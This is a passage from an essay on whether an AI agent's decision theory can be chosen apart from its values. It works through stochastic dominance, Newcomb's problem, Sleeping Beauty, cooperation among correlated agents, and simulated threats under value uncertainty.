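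Doody shows that the principles behind these two arguments conflict. Without the $20, the boxes would offer the same holidays with the same probabilities, which suggests they would be equally good. Adding $20 to the larger box improves it whichever way the coin landed, so it should be better than the regular one. Anyone who thinks it is permissible to take either box has to reject one of these steps.

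The same conflict affects the proposal to use a set of utility functions and prefer an option only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives 10 to skiing and 8 to the beach, the other does the reverse, and both give 1 to the $20. Before the coin's result is known, both functions give the larger box an expected score of 10 and the regular one 9. Once it is known, they rank the boxes in opposite orders. The designer has to decide whether to apply the functions to the gambles or to the actual results.

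Ralf Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues for comparing gambles by stochastic dominance, even when some outcomes are not comparable. Under the usual form of this principle, an option is better if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For an assistant that acts for many people, comparing gambles seems the better policy. If 1,000 customers faced such boxes, always choosing the larger one over the regular one would get them an extra $20,000 and still about 500 of each holiday.

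When all outcomes are comparable, stochastic dominance requires only a ranking of them. Ordinary expected utility and Buchak's rule both respect stochastic dominance, so designers can adopt it before they have a utility function. But it settles few choices. For example, it doesn't settle where Kate should eat, because the new restaurant gives her a higher chance of the best dinner and a higher chance of no dinner at all.

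## Do choices about copies and predictors depend on the values?

After designers settle how an agent should treat risk, they still have to decide which probabilities it should use. Decision theorists disagree about this when an agent's choice is evidence of something it can't affect, such as a prediction someone has already made or a decision a copy of the agent is making elsewhere.

### Newcomb's problem

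The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who devised it. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor has already predicted that the agent will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

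| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each prediction given the agent's choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- **Both boxes:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

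Causal decision theory ignores this correlation because the choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever q is.

People who take one box end up richer, which is the main argument for doing so. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can accept that, before the predictor makes its prediction, it is rational to become disposed to take one box. By the same reasoning, a designer who expects a predictor to study the finished machine has a causal reason to make it take one box.

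This dispute is about which probability belongs in a formula that accepts any utilities, so philosophers can argue about it without knowing what the agent values. If K is a full description of the facts the agent can't influence, evidential theory weights the utility of each outcome by P(K | act) and causal theory by P(K). The theories disagree for anyone who prefers more money if the predictor is perfect, but if it is imperfect, they can agree for some utilities. Suppose $1,000 would pay for a lifesaving operation, so it is worth 0.999 on a scale where getting nothing is worth 0 and $1 million or more is worth about 1. With the 99% predictor, evidential theory then values taking one box at 0.99 and taking both at about 0.999, so both theories recommend taking both.

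### Sleeping Beauty

Copies make this harder, because a utility function must specify whose gains count. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin fell tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. The question is how likely she should think it is that the coin fell heads when she wakes, not knowing which day it is.

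"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because there are three wakings she can't tell apart and only one follows heads. If she learns that it is Monday, a halfer raises the probability of heads to 2/3 and a thirder raises it to 1/2. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observed that 1/2 seems right both before and after she learns that it is Monday, but the ordinary rule for updating beliefs doesn't allow both.

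He proposed working out what she should do without first settling the probability. Suppose that at every waking she can buy, for £x, a ticket that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. On Sunday she knows that she will make the same choice each time, and everyone agrees that the coin has an even chance of falling tails. If she cares about the total over all wakings, perhaps because the money goes to a cause, her expected gain is

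½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she thinks of her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average gain, it is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 0.5 − x,

so she should pay up to 1/2. At 60p, buying gains 10p by the first measure and loses 10p by the second. She therefore bets like a thirder or a halfer depending on what she values, although the coin and her information are the same.

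The average also depends on whom she includes. If she averages over her waking selves and Ω other people, the most she will pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 50p with nobody else, about 65p with ten other people, and close to 67p with a large population.

### Two ways to be selfish

A designer might hope to avoid the question by making the agent selfish. Armstrong showed that this isn't precise enough, using a version in which a machine creates one person if the coin falls heads and two, in identical rooms, if it falls tails. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads each is equally likely to be the one who exists. Beauty's utilities from a policy of buying the ticket are:

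| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person in her own body, so she ignores Snow White's loss. A psychologically selfish Beauty also cares about whoever exists after heads, because that person has the same mind. Neither cares about the other copy after tails. The physically selfish Beauty expects to gain ½ − ¾x, so she pays up to ⅔. The psychologically selfish Beauty expects to gain ½ − x, so she pays up to ½.

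For agents with a shared goal, Armstrong's argument relies mainly on the principle that an agent can commit its later selves to a policy. Selfish copies want different things, so he added the principle that agents should decide alike in any two situations that offer the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities. A causal theorist could object that this principle links the copies' choices even though neither choice causes the other. Armstrong replied that all selfish agents would benefit if everyone followed it.

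### Why Armstrong avoids probabilities

Armstrong noted that an agent's bets don't reveal its probabilities. If Beauty cares about total money but decides only after waking, the most she will pay for the ticket depends on both her decision theory and her credence, the probability she gives to heads:

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Evidential theory | 2/3 | 4/5 |

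The causal theorist counts only the ticket in front of her, while the evidential theorist reasons that if the coin fell tails, she buys two tickets. Someone who sees Beauty pay 2/3 of a pound therefore can't tell whether she is an evidential halfer or a causal thirder. On Sunday she would have wanted to pay that same price. An evidential thirder who pays 75p, however, loses 12.5p on average.

Armstrong also argued that the usual foundations of probability fail here. A forecaster who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but Beauty could count her errors by waking or by experiment. A similar ambiguity could affect an AI system that developers train to forecast, because the way they count its errors can determine its best answer. Suppose the system takes Beauty's place, states a probability p for heads at each waking, and receives a penalty equal to the square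 of its error. If the penalties add up over wakings, the expected penalty is ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/3. If the developers average the penalties within each experiment, the best answer is 1/2.

Armstrong's rule, anthropic decision theory, works with any utility function. The agent treats its decision as linked to another agent's if the other would do the same and their shared belief in the link would make it true. It then maximises expected utility using the probabilities that an outsider would give. Designers can therefore choose this rule before they know the values, but they can't choose the agent's betting odds or leave open how its utility function treats copies. Agents that aren't identical may also disagree about how to divide the gains from acting together. Armstrong assumed that they have an agreed way to divide them.

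### Is credence a separate question?

One objection is that the question of how likely heads is has its own answer, separate from what Beauty should buy. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that such beliefs may be an agent's starting point, justified by basic principles about evidence rather than by the bets they lead to.

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2. Imagine a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. Over many rounds, a third of the money comes from heads, but nobody concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang thinks thirders make this mistake when they count wakings. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) argues for 1/3 by adding an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty. For example, suppose he visits on one of the two days at random. He always finds her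 awake after tails but only half the time after heads, so if he finds her awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3. A halfer can reply that the visitor might have found her asleep, which Beauty could never have observed.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock gives another argument against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, she accepts one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Small bonuses make every bet look slightly favourable to a halfer who judges it on its own. But she loses about 5 either way, because after tails she loses the waking bet twice. Zhang replies that a halfer need not bet at even odds. If she uses evidential theory, she knows that the waking bet would lose 20 in total after tails, so she refuses it.

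This is a good defence of the distinction between credence and betting odds. But Zhang also argues that 1/2 must be correct because evidential theory suits the problem better than causal theory, and this treats the bets as evidence about the credence again. Armstrong's objection then applies, because betting arguments assume something about how much each copy values the others.

Beauty's bets also depend on her attitude to risk. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, lets her stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, both on Sunday and at each waking. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything on tails every time, which leaves her with eight times her money or nothing. To maximise long-run growth over many experiments, she should bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. She gets the same answer whether she reasons on Sunday with a probability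 of 1/2 for heads or on waking with 1/3, because in both cases she maximises log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b), where b is the fraction she stakes at each waking.

Abramowitz also proved that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase this growth will never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but a halfer might. But his halfer evaluates each waking bet as if she made it only once. A halfer who counts the bet twice when the coin lands tails accepts the same bets as the thirder.

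The question of what credence Beauty should have may well have its own answer, and a system that people ask for honest probabilities would need it. But that answer would not determine what she should buy, because even a halfer who cares about total money might pay up to 1/2 or up to 2/3, depending on her decision theory.

### Cooperating with distant agents

Agents who are not copies may still reason alike. Oesterheld adapted a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who calls cooperation based on such similarity superrationality. Twenty people who think in similar ways each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the player $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Under causal theory, a player should defect, because defecting pays $5 more whatever the others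 do. Under evidential theory, a player should cooperate if doing so raises the probability that each other player cooperates by at least about 13 percentage points (5/38).

This conflict arises in the game only because each player wants money for herself. Cooperating adds $38 to the total and defecting only $5, so if she cared equally about everyone's money, cooperating would be the right choice under causal theory too.

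*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to civilisations that can never contact each other. Oesterheld thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do but have other goals. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. One of those agents may care mostly about art and be able to relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little art. If she helps, that is evidence that the other agent will too, and if both help, each does better by their own values.

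Oesterheld argues that decision theory and values are independent in principle. Sadists playing for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate, however bad the result. But the argument gives a reason to cooperate only to agents with certain values. They must care about the state of the world, including places where other cooperators may live, and not only about their own actions or experiences. Someone who cares only about Earth gains nothing when a distant civilisation adopts her goals. The agents must also be able to learn something about each other's values and to help each other, and they must gain from the exchange.

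The values also affect how agents should cooperate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each civilisation. This is true for someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing but not for someone who wants the highest average. A new person with a wellbeing of 6 raises the average if everyone else is at 5 and lowers it if everyone else is at 7, so the value of creating that person depends on wellbeing in other civilisations.

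Treutlein also shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Otherwise, some of them could do better without anyone doing worse. One way to choose the weights is to put every utility function on a standard scale and add them up, but this can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. Treutlein prefers a method from bargaining theory, but it requires knowing what each agent could get without a deal, which is unclear when nobody ever negotiates. A designer could therefore build in a general willingness to cooperate, but the agent would need detailed values to act on it.

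All this is speculative, because nobody can observe the distant agents or measure how closely their decisions match ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research states that the organisation does not currently prioritise it.

### Threats and uncertain values

Agents who can predict or simulate others can also threaten them. In the discussion of Armstrong's strawberry argument, Wei Dai asked Rohin Shah about a person who suspects she is living in a simulation whose creators will punish her unless she obeys. Dai expected AI systems to be good at estimating how many such simulations exist. But he thought responding well also requires answering hard questions about decision theory and morality, such as how much she should care about her simulated copies compared with what she would give up in the real world.

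Shah replied that once someone has determined which universes to care about, decision theory should reduce to the mathematical and empirical question of which decision procedure gets the most value across them. He accepted that the moral questions would remain, but expected AI systems to be able to reason about them as people do.

Dai then argued that uncertainty about values makes a person easier to threaten. Suppose an attacker demands resources that she could use to create happy lives worth 1,000, and threatens to create suffering worth S if she refuses. If she is sure that happiness and suffering count equally, refusing is worth 1,000 − S, so she refuses if S is below 1,000. If she is sure that only suffering matters, the happy lives count for nothing and she gives in to any threat. If she gives each view a probability of one half and can put them on a common scale, refusing is worth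 500 − S, so the attacker needs to threaten only half as much suffering as in the first case.

Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values could help avoid significant risks here in a way that an AI's good intentions would not. He also hoped laws would stop people from carrying out such threats. Dai thought such laws would have to be very intrusive, since someone could create simulated suffering on a private computer.

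Shah's reply about decision procedures restores the separation only for someone who already knows which universes matter and what is valuable in them. Comparing procedures is then much like comparing strategies in Newcomb's problem with the payoffs given. Even then, a causal decision theorist may object that the procedure that earns the most need not be the rational one, since people who take one box earn more but, on the causal view, choose irrationally.

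The reply concedes Dai's point for someone who doesn't yet know her values. Whether she should adopt a firm policy of refusing can depend on those values, even though an attacker who can predict a refusal has no reason to make the threat. Suppose attackers sometimes misjudge her and, in 1% of cases, create suffering with a value of −800 after she refuses. If giving in always prevents the suffering, a policy of refusing is worth 1,000 − 8 = 992 on the first view and −8 on the second, while a policy of giving in is worth 0 on both. She should refuse on the first view and give in on the second, so designers can't choose between these policies until they know how much happiness counts against suffering.
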